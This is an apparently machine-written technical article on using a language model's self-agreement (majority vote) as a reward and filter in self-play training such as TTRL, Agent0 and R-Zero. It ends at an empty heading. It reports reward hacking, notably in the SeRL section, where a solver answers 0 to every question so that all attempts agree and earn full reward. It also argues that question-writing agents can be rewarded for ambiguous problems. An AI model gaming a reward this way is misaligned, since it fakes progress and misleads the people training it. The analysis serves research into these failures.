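# Self-consistency as a reward and as a check for language-model agents, and why it fails on tasks without checkable answers

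## Using a model's agreement with itself in place of an answer key

Self-consistency is the share of a language model's sampled answers to a question that match the most common answer. Researchers use it as a stand-in for correctness when they have no answer key. They ask the model the same question several times, accept the most common answer (a majority vote), and trust it more when the majority is larger. The technique dates from 2022, when researchers used it to pick a final answer to a reasoning problem. They have since used it as a training signal, including for agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and call tools such as a code interpreter. Self-play systems such as Agent0 rely on it in mathematics.

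Self-agreement is an attractive substitute for an answer key because it requires only computing power for extra samples, not expert time. But a model that makes the same mistake nine times in ten also agrees with itself very well. When can agreement replace an answer key, and what happens to it once a model is trained to increase it? On tasks with no single answer to agree on, such as writing a report, what evidence should support a replacement score before anyone relies on it?

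### One question, ten samples

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable next word, PaLM ignored the second stop, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. The researchers then sampled solutions, which lets chance into the choice of words, and two of these reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both end stretches from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

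Suppose ten samples give 25 seven times, 40 twice and 45 once. The majority vote returns 25, and self-consistency is 0.7. If a training program then grades further attempts against that 25, it becomes a pseudo-label, an answer that the model produced and that training treats as correct. A gold label is a reference answer that someone obtained independently of the model. Here the gold label is also 25, but the procedure doesn't require the two to match. If seven samples had left out the second stop, the pseudo-label would be 40 and self-consistency would still be 0.7.

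The vote also requires a program that can extract one final answer from each solution and decide whether two answers are the same, which is trivial for numbers. Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, and thought it could extend to open-ended text only with a good measure of whether two texts agree. Mathematics problems with such answers are checkable tasks, meaning that a fixed procedure can mark the result right or wrong, for instance by matching a number or running a test. Matching a number normally requires a gold label, but self-consistency matches against the model's most common answer instead.

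### From votes to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a task, including any tool calls. A reward is a score that training uses to change the model's weights. It can come from a gold label, a test suite, a learned judge or the policy's own agreement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey these sources in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and warn that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

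With agreement as the source, the rule is short: a rollout earns 1 if its final answer matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. A training method then has to turn these ones and zeros into an update. The usual choice is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one question and scores each against the rest of the group. The resulting number, the advantage, is the rollout's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

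$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes the words of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In Henry's case the ten rewards average 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.46, so each rollout that ended in 25 gets an advantage of about +0.65 and each of the other three gets about −1.53. The full objective also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither of these depends on whether 25 was the right answer.

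*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger on questions where nearly all the rollouts earn the same reward. If nine of ten samples agree, the one that differs gets an advantage of −3 and each of the nine gets +0.33. When the reward is agreement, the sample that differs may be the only correct one in the group. If all ten agree, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the question doesn't push the model in either direction.

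### How the vote moved from answering to training

Wang and colleagues used the name self-consistency for the whole procedure of sampling solutions and voting on the answer, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. With 40 samples per question, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree on a wrong answer. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution. The better version scored 74.1%, no better than the plain vote, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. This suggests that the useful information was in how often an answer appeared. The gain also depended on the model already having some skill. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model,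 improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) then used voting to select training data. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, they sampled 32 solutions to each training question from PaLM-540B and fine-tuned the model on those that reached the majority answer. In one example, about a restaurant bill with a 20% tip, two solutions gave $108 and were kept. A third left out the appetizer, gave $96, and was dropped. With voting at answer time both before and after training, GSM8K accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. A single solution from the trained model was about as accurate as a vote before training, or more accurate. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) describes this family of methods as moving gains from answer time into the model's weights.

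Huang and colleagues stated that the most consistent answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". They justified training on it anyway by measuring accuracy on GSM8K's training questions, where answers with larger majorities were more often correct. Wrong majority answers tended to have fewer solutions that reached them, so they added little noise to the training data.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used the majority vote as a reward. It sampled 64 responses per question to find the majority answer, then trained the model with GRPO on 32 of them, with a reward of 1 for matching that answer and 0 otherwise. In its best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The model had trained on those same problems without their answers, so the figure measures adaptation to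 a known set of questions. The trained model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. But training on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Huang and colleagues' filter used majority answers collected before fine-tuning began, while TTRL takes new majority votes as the model changes. This can help because a better model produces more accurate majority answers. On AMC, another competition set, a smaller Qwen model finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above the score of its initial majority vote, which it could not have reached by only learning to imitate its original votes.

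### What more samples can and cannot remove

The arithmetic of voting is easiest with two possible answers and five independent samples. Say each sample is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right when three, four or five samples are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 \approx 0.68$$

So the vote is right 68% of the time, a modest gain over 60% for a single sample. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 32%, so voting does worse than a single sample. More samples widen the gap between the two figures, to about 85% and 15% with 25 samples and about 98% and 2% with 101.

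Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about panels of voters, supports using agreement in place of an answer key. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves it for independent classifiers: if each is right with probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as their number grows. The result depends on that probability being above one half for each question, not just on average. A model that is right 60% of the time across a benchmark may be right nearly always on some questions and hardly ever on others.

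Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the vote's error into two parts along these lines. One is bias: on a given question, the model's most likely answer is either right or wrong. The other is sampling noise, the chance that a finite sample elects something other than that most likely answer. If each sample is right with probability ρ, the noise after m samples is at most

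$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

which shrinks exponentially as m grows. The bias contains no m at all. At ρ = 0.4 the five-sample vote was right 32% of the time only because noise sometimes overturned a wrong favourite, and extra samples take that luck away. The vote converges on the model's most likely answer, right or wrong.

Voting works somewhat better with three or more possible answers, because the correct answer can win without a majority. If 40% of samples are right and the rest are spread evenly over six different errors, the correct answer is four times as common as each error, and a large vote will select it. If the other 60% all make the same error, the vote will select that error. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that accuracy goes to zero once any single wrong answer is more probable than the right one.

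*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva models, noted that majority voting levels off quickly while the chance of at least one correct sample keeps rising. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured this gap using published logs. With 10,000 samples per GSM8K problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer on nearly every problem, but its majority vote levelled off at 87% accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter version levelled off higher, at 97%. On the harder MATH-500, a one-billion-parameter Llama model produced at least one correct answer in 256 samples for 88% of problems, but its vote levelled off at 45% accuracy after about 64 samples. The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of problems. The other 25 points came from problems where the errors were scattered enough for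 the correct answer to win the vote without a majority of the samples.

### Choosing, training and gating

The same vote can serve three purposes, and a wrong majority costs something different in each.

Agreement does the least harm when it is used only to choose an answer once. If the vote picks 40 when the correct answer is 25, someone receives a wrong answer, but the model doesn't change, so the mistake doesn't affect the next question. On a given set of questions, the error rate can't fall below the share for which the model's most common answer is wrong, and a few hundred gold labels are enough to estimate that share.

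*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a training loop that samples answers from the current model, rewards agreement with the majority answer, updates the weights, and repeats with the updated model. Suppose seven of Henry's ten samples give 40. The update makes 40 more probable, so eight samples may give it in the next round, and nine in the round after that. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns reward and so gains a larger share of the vote. An error that would otherwise have affected one answer now shapes later labels, and it can spread to other questions because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The loop strengthens correct majority answers in the same way, which is why this training can raise accuracy for a time before some runs collapse.

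The remaining use is gating, which means using a score to accept or reject an output, a training example or a model update. Gating on self-consistency has a reasonable basis. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that self-consistency was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and they proposed using low agreement as a sign of low model confidence. Huang and colleagues used such a gate when they had a model generate its own practice questions and kept only those with a highly confident answer.

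If a gate accepts an answer when at least eight of ten samples agree, a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time passes about 93% of the time. A question on which the model gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time passes just as often. The gate is good at filtering out questions on which the model's answers vary, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently. Wang and colleagues likewise point out in the 2026 analysis that the agreement share indicates whether a fresh sample would yield the same answer, but doesn't determine whether that answer is correct. How many wrong answers a gate accepts therefore depends on how common consistent mistakes are among the questions it sees, which can only be measured with gold labels or some other outside check.

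Using agreement as a reward can also make it less useful as a check. The favourable correlations on GSM8K come from models that had not yet been trained to agree with themselves. After such training, a high share of matching answers may show only that the model has learned to agree with itself, and a threshold set on the original model may no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

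## How Agent0 trains two agents on agreement

TTRL trained without an answer key but still used questions written by people. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) needs neither. It starts with two copies of one base model and trains one, the curriculum agent, to write mathematics problems and the other, the executor agent, to solve them with a Python interpreter. In place of human data, it uses self-consistency to set most of the curriculum agent's reward, choose the problems the executor trains on, and supply the answers for marking the executor's attempts.

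Each iteration has two stages. In the first, GRPO trains the curriculum agent for five steps while the executor's weights stay fixed. In the second, Xia and colleagues freeze the curriculum agent, use it to generate a large pool of tasks, filter the pool, and train the executor on what remains for up to 40 steps. Their main runs repeat this three times. They prompt the curriculum agent to write a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to give its final answer. None of the reward formulas uses that answer, because the executor's majority vote takes its place.

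### The reward for writing a task

The current executor attempts each new task ten times. Let p be its self-consistency on the task. The uncertainty reward is then

$$R_{\text{unc}} = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

A task earns a reward of 0 when all ten of the executor's attempts agree, 0.6 when seven agree, and the maximum of 1 when five agree. Below that the reward falls again, to 0.2 when all ten answers differ. The reward is meant to favour tasks at the edge of the executor's ability, which it solves on some attempts but not all.

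Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, a forerunner of Agent0 without tools, used the same formula and gave a theoretical reason for it. They drew on earlier results in which the distance between the current policy and the best possible one is at least

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

where p is the chance of success and β is a constant of the training method. This lower bound is largest at p = 0.5, so a half-solved task should offer the most to learn. But success in this argument means earning the reward, and both systems give the reward for matching the vote. The bound therefore concerns how much the solver can still learn about matching its own majority answer. That amounts to learning mathematics only where the majority is right.

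Agent0 adds a reward for tasks that lead the executor to run code:

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \gamma \cdot \min(N_{\text{tool}},\, 4)$$

Here N is the number of interpreter outputs in an attempt and γ is a scaling constant. N is capped at four, so further calls add no reward. The interpreter also returns error messages as output, so a failed call appears to count as much as a useful one.

A repetition penalty discourages the curriculum agent from writing one problem many times. It compares tasks by BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation, and groups similar ones into clusters. Each task loses an amount proportional to its cluster's share of the batch. In a batch of 128 with a penalty weight of 1, a task in a cluster of 32 loses 0.25. The complete reward is

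$$R_C = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_{\text{unc}} R_{\text{unc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}} R_{\text{tool}} - R_{\text{rep}}\bigr)$$

where the λs are weights and the format term cancels the reward of any output that lacks the required layout.

After training the curriculum agent, Xia and colleagues keep only the tasks whose self-consistency is within a distance δ of 0.5. They set δ to 0.25 and state that this retains tasks between 0.3 and 0.8, but the correct range is 0.25 to 0.75. With ten attempts, that means three to seven matching answers, as R-Zero correctly states. A range of 0.3 to 0.8 would also admit tasks on which eight attempts agree.

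### Ten attempts split five, three and two

One of Agent0's published sample tasks asks for the smallest number of points in a square of side 1 that guarantees that two of them are at most 0.25 apart. The correct answer is 25. An easy mistake is to cut the square into 16 cells of side 0.25 and answer 17, since two of 17 points must share a cell. But the diagonal of a cell is about 0.35, so two points in the same cell can still be too far apart. Even 18 points can be arranged in six staggered rows of three with no two closer than about 0.28. A finer grid of 36 cells leads to 37, which is enough points but not the fewest.

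Suppose that five of the executor's ten attempts answer 17, three answer 25 and two answer 37. Self-consistency is 0.5, so the curriculum agent earns the full uncertainty reward, and the task passes the filter with 17 as its pseudo-label. The executor's ten rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage scaled by 0.5 |
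|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (most common) | 5 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 25 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 37 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Training makes the three correct attempts less probable, by the same amount as the two that answered 37. In practice, Agent0 samples 16 fresh attempts per task and compares their answers with the stored label, but the advantages are the same whenever half of them answer 17. TTRL took a new vote as the model changed, whereas Agent0 keeps the label from the filtering stage throughout the iteration. Even if the executor came to favour 25, it would still be rewarded for answering 17.

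Xia and colleagues recognise that a majority answer is less reliable when agreement is low. Their variant of GRPO, ambiguity-dynamic policy optimization (ADPO), makes two changes for low-agreement tasks. One is to multiply every advantage by f(p), which increases with self-consistency. The last column of the table uses f(p) = p as an illustration. The update is then half as strong but still favours the answer 17.

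The other change concerns clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of a step. GRPO compares a token's new probability with its probability before the update (a token is a word or piece of a word), and stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes an upper bound. Xia and colleagues found that this bound mostly held back improbable tokens. They argue that on ambiguous tasks the correct reasoning often lies among the model's improbable responses, so ADPO raises the bound when self-consistency is low. Its objective contains the term

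$$\min\bigl(r_i \tilde{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_i,\ 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}(x))\,\tilde{A}_i\bigr)$$

where r is the probability ratio and Ã the scaled advantage. The formula has a consequence that works against this argument. The upper bound takes effect only when the advantage is positive, since for a negative advantage the minimum selects the unclipped term. In the example, a looser bound gives more room to the attempts that answered 17 and does nothing for those that answered 25. It can help an unusual line of reasoning, provided that the reasoning ends in the majority answer.

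### What the training added

Agent0 raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, from 49.2 to 58.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model already scored 53.2 when Xia and colleagues gave it the interpreter, so the tool accounts for about four of the nine points and training for the other five. The 18% gain reported in the abstract is relative to the untrained model without the interpreter, and the gain is about 9% relative to the untrained model with it.

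The average was 55.1 after one iteration, 56.5 after two and 58.2 after three. On AIME 2024 the model went from 20.9 with the tool to 28.0 after training, and on the easier GSM8K from 90.7 to 94.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base gained almost everything at once: it went from 44.2 with the tool to 51.9 after the first iteration, and the next two added only 0.6. These benchmarks have gold labels, so the improvement isn't just the executor agreeing with itself more often. Xia and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

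| Version of Agent0 | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58.2 | 36.7 |
| Curriculum agent left untrained | 46.8 | 29.5 |
| No tool reward | 48.7 | 31.8 |
| No repetition penalty | 47.9 | 31.3 |
| Standard GRPO in place of ADPO | 56.2 | 34.9 |
| No multi-turn reasoning | 55.9 | 35.3 |

All three changes to the curriculum agent left the executor worse at mathematics than the untrained base model. The executor still learned from majority votes in these runs, so the choice of questions mattered a great deal. The damage isn't inevitable, since in R-Zero the solver trained on questions from an untrained question writer finished at 52.1, above its base of 48.6. In Agent0, ADPO contributed only two points. No run replaced the pseudo-labels with correct answers, so the table doesn't show how much wrong votes hurt training.

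The tasks seem to have become harder during training. The first-iteration executor passed 64.0% of tasks from the first curriculum agent, 58.5% from the second and 51.0% from the third, while the average number of tool calls per task rose from 1.65 to 2.60. Xia and colleagues take the falling pass rate as evidence of rising difficulty, but a growing share of faulty tasks would also lower it.

### What the interpreter confirms

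Code execution is Agent0's only source of information outside the two models. If the executor writes a program to sum a long series, Python computes the sum correctly even where the model's own arithmetic would go wrong, which is an advantage over voting on unaided reasoning. But running a program doesn't show that it fits the problem. In the example of the square, Python would confirm that 16 + 1 = 17. It also doesn't show that the problem has an answer, and the final reward still depends on the vote.

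Several of the published sample tasks are faulty. In one from the third iteration, a circle is divided into 2023 equal arcs and two diametrically opposite points are red, but no two division points are opposite each other when the number of arcs is odd. A task from the first iteration is to prove an inequality, which leaves no final answer to vote on. Another is to find the sum of all n for which the polynomial x³ − 2023x² + nx − 1 has three distinct positive integer roots. No such n exists, because the roots would have to multiply to 1 and three distinct positive integers can't, so the sum is 0 only because it has no terms. Xia and colleagues don't report what reward these tasks earned or whether they passed the filter.

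The formula for the complete reward shows that faults of this kind need not lower the reward. A task affects the reward only through its layout, how much the executor's answers agree, the number of tool calls and the task's resemblance to others in the batch. Suppose the executor attempts two tasks ten times each. The first is sound but hard, and the executor solves it five times while its wrong answers scatter. The second is badly worded and has two natural readings, each of which five attempts adopt. Self-consistency is 0.5 for both, so the two tasks earn the same reward if they also match in tool use and in resemblance to other tasks. This is an inference from the formula, and Xia and colleagues did not measure it.

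The problem could also grow during training. As the executor improves, it may solve the sound problem seven times in ten and later nine, which lowers the uncertainty reward from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.2. Better mathematics doesn't settle which reading of an ambiguous sentence the writer meant, so the ambiguous problem can keep earning the full reward. Over many updates, GRPO would then make ambiguous wording more probable. ADPO wouldn't prevent this, because it changes the executor's updates and not the curriculum agent's reward. The same reasoning applies to *VisPlay* (2025), which uses the uncertainty reward for questions about images and treats agreement close to 0.5 as a proxy for difficulty.

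### How accurate the votes were in R-Zero

R-Zero is the best test of this inference because researchers have examined both its pseudo-labels and its questions. It trains a Challenger to write problems and a Solver to answer them, using the same uncertainty reward as Agent0 but no interpreter or tool reward. In each iteration, the Challenger writes 8,000 candidate questions. Three iterations raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1.

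Huang, Yu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the three iterations and compared the pseudo-labels with GPT-4o's answers, which they assumed to be correct. The labels matched 79% of the time in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The Solver from the first iteration, without further training, answered 59% of the first set of questions correctly but only 47% of the third. As the Challenger wrote harder questions, the vote became less accurate.

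In a longer run they used Google's Gemini as the reference. They also tried a version in which a single model played both roles:

| Solver training steps | Two models: mathematics average | Two models: labels correct | One model: mathematics average | One model: labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
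| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

At step 45, label accuracy was 63% measured against GPT-4o's answers and 49% measured against Gemini's. The two measurements used different samples as well as different reference models, so the level of accuracy is uncertain, but both series fall steeply. Neither model's answers are strictly gold labels, and when a question has no right answer, a match with another model means very little.

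The single model labelled its own questions less accurately at every stage, and its mathematics score fell from the first checkpoint on. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Agent0 also keeps its two agents separate, but both start from the same weights, so they probably share many mistakes at first.

The two-model version reached its best mathematics score when fewer than half of its labels matched Gemini's. Huang, Yu and colleagues found no fixed level of label accuracy at which performance started to fall. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. The researchers concluded that wrong labels aren't the only cause of the decline, and perhaps not the main one.

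### Whether the filter removes bad questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues describe their filter as quality control. They argue that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed, so discarding such questions should improve the training data. Without the filter, the mathematics average dropped from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7.

*Questioning the Questions* (2026), an audit of why R-Zero collapses, examined the questions themselves. It sampled 200 from each of five rounds and used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, to assess whether they were valid. The proportion of invalid questions grew over the rounds, and the filter increased it further. In the fifth round, only 27.64% of the questions that passed the filter were valid. (The audit gives the filter's range as 0.3 to 0.8, the same as Agent0's stated range and wider than the three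 to seven matches in R-Zero's paper.)

The two findings are compatible. The filter's lower limit removes questions that produce widely scattered answers, and many of those questions are probably faulty. Its upper limit removes questions that the Solver answers consistently, which it can do only if they are fairly clear. If the upper limit discards enough clear questions, faulty questions make up a larger share of the rest. The filter may still improve training, since questions with near-unanimous answers offer little to learn from. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the formula, which can't distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones in the band around 0.5.

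The audit then tested whether invalid questions harm the Solver, using two training sets of 1,273 questions that had 766 valid questions in common. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other by GPT-5.6-Sol, which was instructed to keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible. The audit concluded that invalid questions contribute to the Solver's decline. This comparison is stronger evidence than the falling label accuracy, because most of the data stayed the same and only the faults changed. Its weakness is that the same model identified and repaired the faults.

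The repetition penalty also misses some repeated problems, because it compares their wording rather than their mathematics. *Questioning the Questions* found mathematically equivalent problems that BLEU had placed in separate clusters. In the earlier arithmetic, 32 versions of one problem in a single cluster each lost 0.25. If rewording splits them into four clusters of eight, each version loses about 0.06.

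Agent0 uses the same uncertainty reward as R-Zero and the same kind of repetition penalty, so the audit is a serious warning about Agent0 too. The 27.64% figure doesn't apply to Agent0, because its tool reward favours problems that lead to computation, which could make its questions better or worse posed than R-Zero's.

Some follow-up work changes the reward without addressing whether the questions are valid. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a term for disagreement among several variants of the Solver, each of which takes its own vote. This should help find questions on which different solvers make different mistakes. But an ambiguous question can also divide the variants, so the new term may reward ambiguity a second time.

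### The same vote on problems that people wrote

A comparison in *SeRL* by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggests that the weak part of these systems is the questions more than the vote. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, for one round on the MATH training set, which contains 7,500 problems written by people. The model scored 49.7 on MATH-500 when trained with rewards based on the answer key and 49.8 with majority-vote rewards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.8 and 75.4, respectively. On sound problems within the models' reach, agreement worked as well as the answer key, at least for one round.

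SeRL starts from 500 of these problems. It shows the model a few examples, has it write new problems in the same style, and rewards answers that match the majority answer. The model receives no reward for writing problems, so training doesn't push it towards ambiguous ones. After three rounds, the Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 47.6 to 52.6.

SeRL also filters its problems by agreement, and removing that filter exposed a different exploit, this time in the solver. The average reward kept rising, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell sharply after about 100 steps and ended at 11.6. Many responses contained correct reasoning and then gave 0 as the final answer. If every attempt ends in 0, all the attempts agree and each earns the full reward. Fang and colleagues trace the behaviour to questions too hard for the model to answer consistently, and they no longer saw it with the filter in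 place.

Agent0 has a second obstacle to this exploit, because its curriculum agent earns no uncertainty reward from a task on which every answer is the same. Training moves the executor towards full agreement, but it moves the curriculum agent towards tasks on which half the answers match. This discourages a constant answer but not a supply of questions with no settled answer, which would keep agreement near one half and the curriculum agent's reward near its maximum.

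### Absolute Zero and rewards from execution

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also trains a model on tasks it writes itself, but a Python interpreter supplies the answers. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, one of which the solver has to supply. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program and the result becomes the gold label.

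This procedure also checks whether the task is well posed. Zhao and colleagues reject a program that crashes, returns nothing or uses certain unsafe packages. They run each program twice and discard it if the outputs differ, since a program that behaves randomly has no single correct output. When the solver has to find an input, they run the program on its answer in Python and reward any input that produces the required output, so a task can have several right answers.

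Let s be the share of attempts that are actually correct. The model's reward for proposing a task is

$$R_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same split of five, three and two could occur when the task is to predict a program's output. If the answer with three votes is what the program returns, those three attempts earn the reward, s is 0.3, and the proposal earns 0.7. If none of the three answers is right, neither the attempts nor the proposal earn a reward. In both cases, Agent0's uncertainty reward would be 1, and its executor would learn the answer with five votes.

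With Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues raised the mathematics average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 23.9 to 39.1 and its coding average from 56.6 to 61.6, although the training contained no ordinary mathematics problems. In Xia and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base, however, Absolute Zero scored 52.6 in mathematics despite its correct rewards, behind R-Zero at 54.7 and Agent0 at 58.2, and slightly below the untrained model with an interpreter. This doesn't show that agreement is the better reward, because Absolute Zero trains on puzzles about code and depends on the skill carrying over to mathematics, whereas the other two train on mathematics directly.

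*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave Absolute Zero a proposal reward that, like R-Zero's, peaks when half the attempts succeed. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, which suggests that R-Zero's gains came from other parts of its design. The experiment still used Python to mark the answers, so it tested the preference for half-solved tasks but not the use of votes as labels.

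Checking tasks by execution doesn't prevent every bad task. *Tool-R0* (2026), a self-play system for learning to call tools, reports that in rare cases smaller models wrote tasks that passed the programmatic checks but were poor training material. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which covers questions about video, a program fixes the correct answer but a model words the question, and the wording can still be ambiguous or give the answer away. The system therefore filters proposed questions with a program and also trains on a standard version of each one. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) relies partly on people, showing the question writer a small number of human-written examples.

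These remedies need either a program that can determine the answer or people who supply sound examples. Huang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero lacks a clear standard of correctness for creative writing and dialogue. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed studies of self-play in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found them concentrated in fields where a program can verify the result.

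## How training on agreement raises accuracy and then lowers it

R-Zero's mathematics score rose for 45 steps of solver training but had fallen by step 60. Faulty questions probably contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because training on agreement often produces the same rise and fall on problems that people wrote. Accuracy first rises about as fast as it does with gold labels, then falls, sometimes almost to zero, while the reward keeps rising.

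### What one update does to the majority answer

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) works out what a majority-vote reward does to a model's answers to a single question. Let p be the probability that a sampled solution ends in the majority answer. The analysis starts from a standard objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form, in which the current probability of each response is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the response's reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

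A majority vote gives every response a reward of 1 or 0, so the new probability of the majority answer is

$$p^{*} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.72 per step, so a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93.

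Suppose the model gives its most common answer 40% of the time on each of two questions. That answer is right on question A but wrong on question B, where the model gives the right answer 20% of the time.

| Step | Majority answer's probability (both questions) | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
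| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Average accuracy rises from 30% to 48%, although the model has almost stopped giving the right answer to B. The gain comes from A, where the model already preferred the right answer and now gives it nearly every time. He et al. call this sharpening.

The figures are idealised, since a real update moves p only part of the way to p\*. They also depend on measuring the penalty from the current policy, which changes at each step. Measuring the penalty from the original model throughout would stop p at 0.64, provided the majority answer never changed.

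In practice, a fixed reference model restrains training very little. When He and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.005, it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the reward and the penalty conflict, which makes training oscillate. A simpler explanation from the formula is that the penalty hardly opposes full agreement, because at β = 0.005 the best policy multiplies the original odds by $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits.

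### Where repeated updates lead

He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 under two assumptions. One is that the majority answer stays the same at every step. The other is that every update makes progress. Their statement of the theorem asks only that p rise each time, which isn't quite enough, because ever smaller rises could stop short of 1. The proof uses a stronger version, in which update k covers a fraction η of the distance to p\* that never drops below some fixed minimum. Writing a for $e^{1/\beta}$, the remaining distance to 1 shrinks according to

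$$1 - p_{k+1} = (1 - p_k)\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(a-1)\,p_k}{1 + (a-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

Near p = 1, a full step (η = 1) multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 when β = 1. In the limit, every solution ends in the first majority answer. Those solutions keep the relative proportions they had in the original model, so training has added no new way of solving the problem.

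To test the assumptions, the researchers trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step to reduce noise in the vote. The most common answer to each problem started with between 7% and 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answers had between 98.5% and 99.8%, so training can turn even a very weak preference into near-certainty.

A model that trains on one problem at a time avoids the main difficulty of ordinary training, where the same weights serve thousands of questions and an update on one can change the majority answer to another. Majorities must have changed this way in the TTRL run on AMC that finished well above its first majority vote. If they had stayed fixed, the model's accuracy on its training questions could only have ended up equal to that of the first vote.

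By the same reasoning, sharpening can explain only part of the fall. It can make a model lose right answers that were in the minority, as on question B, but it can't take accuracy on the training questions far below the accuracy of the first majority vote. For accuracy to fall almost to zero, majority answers must change from right to wrong.

### The rise and fall on large training sets

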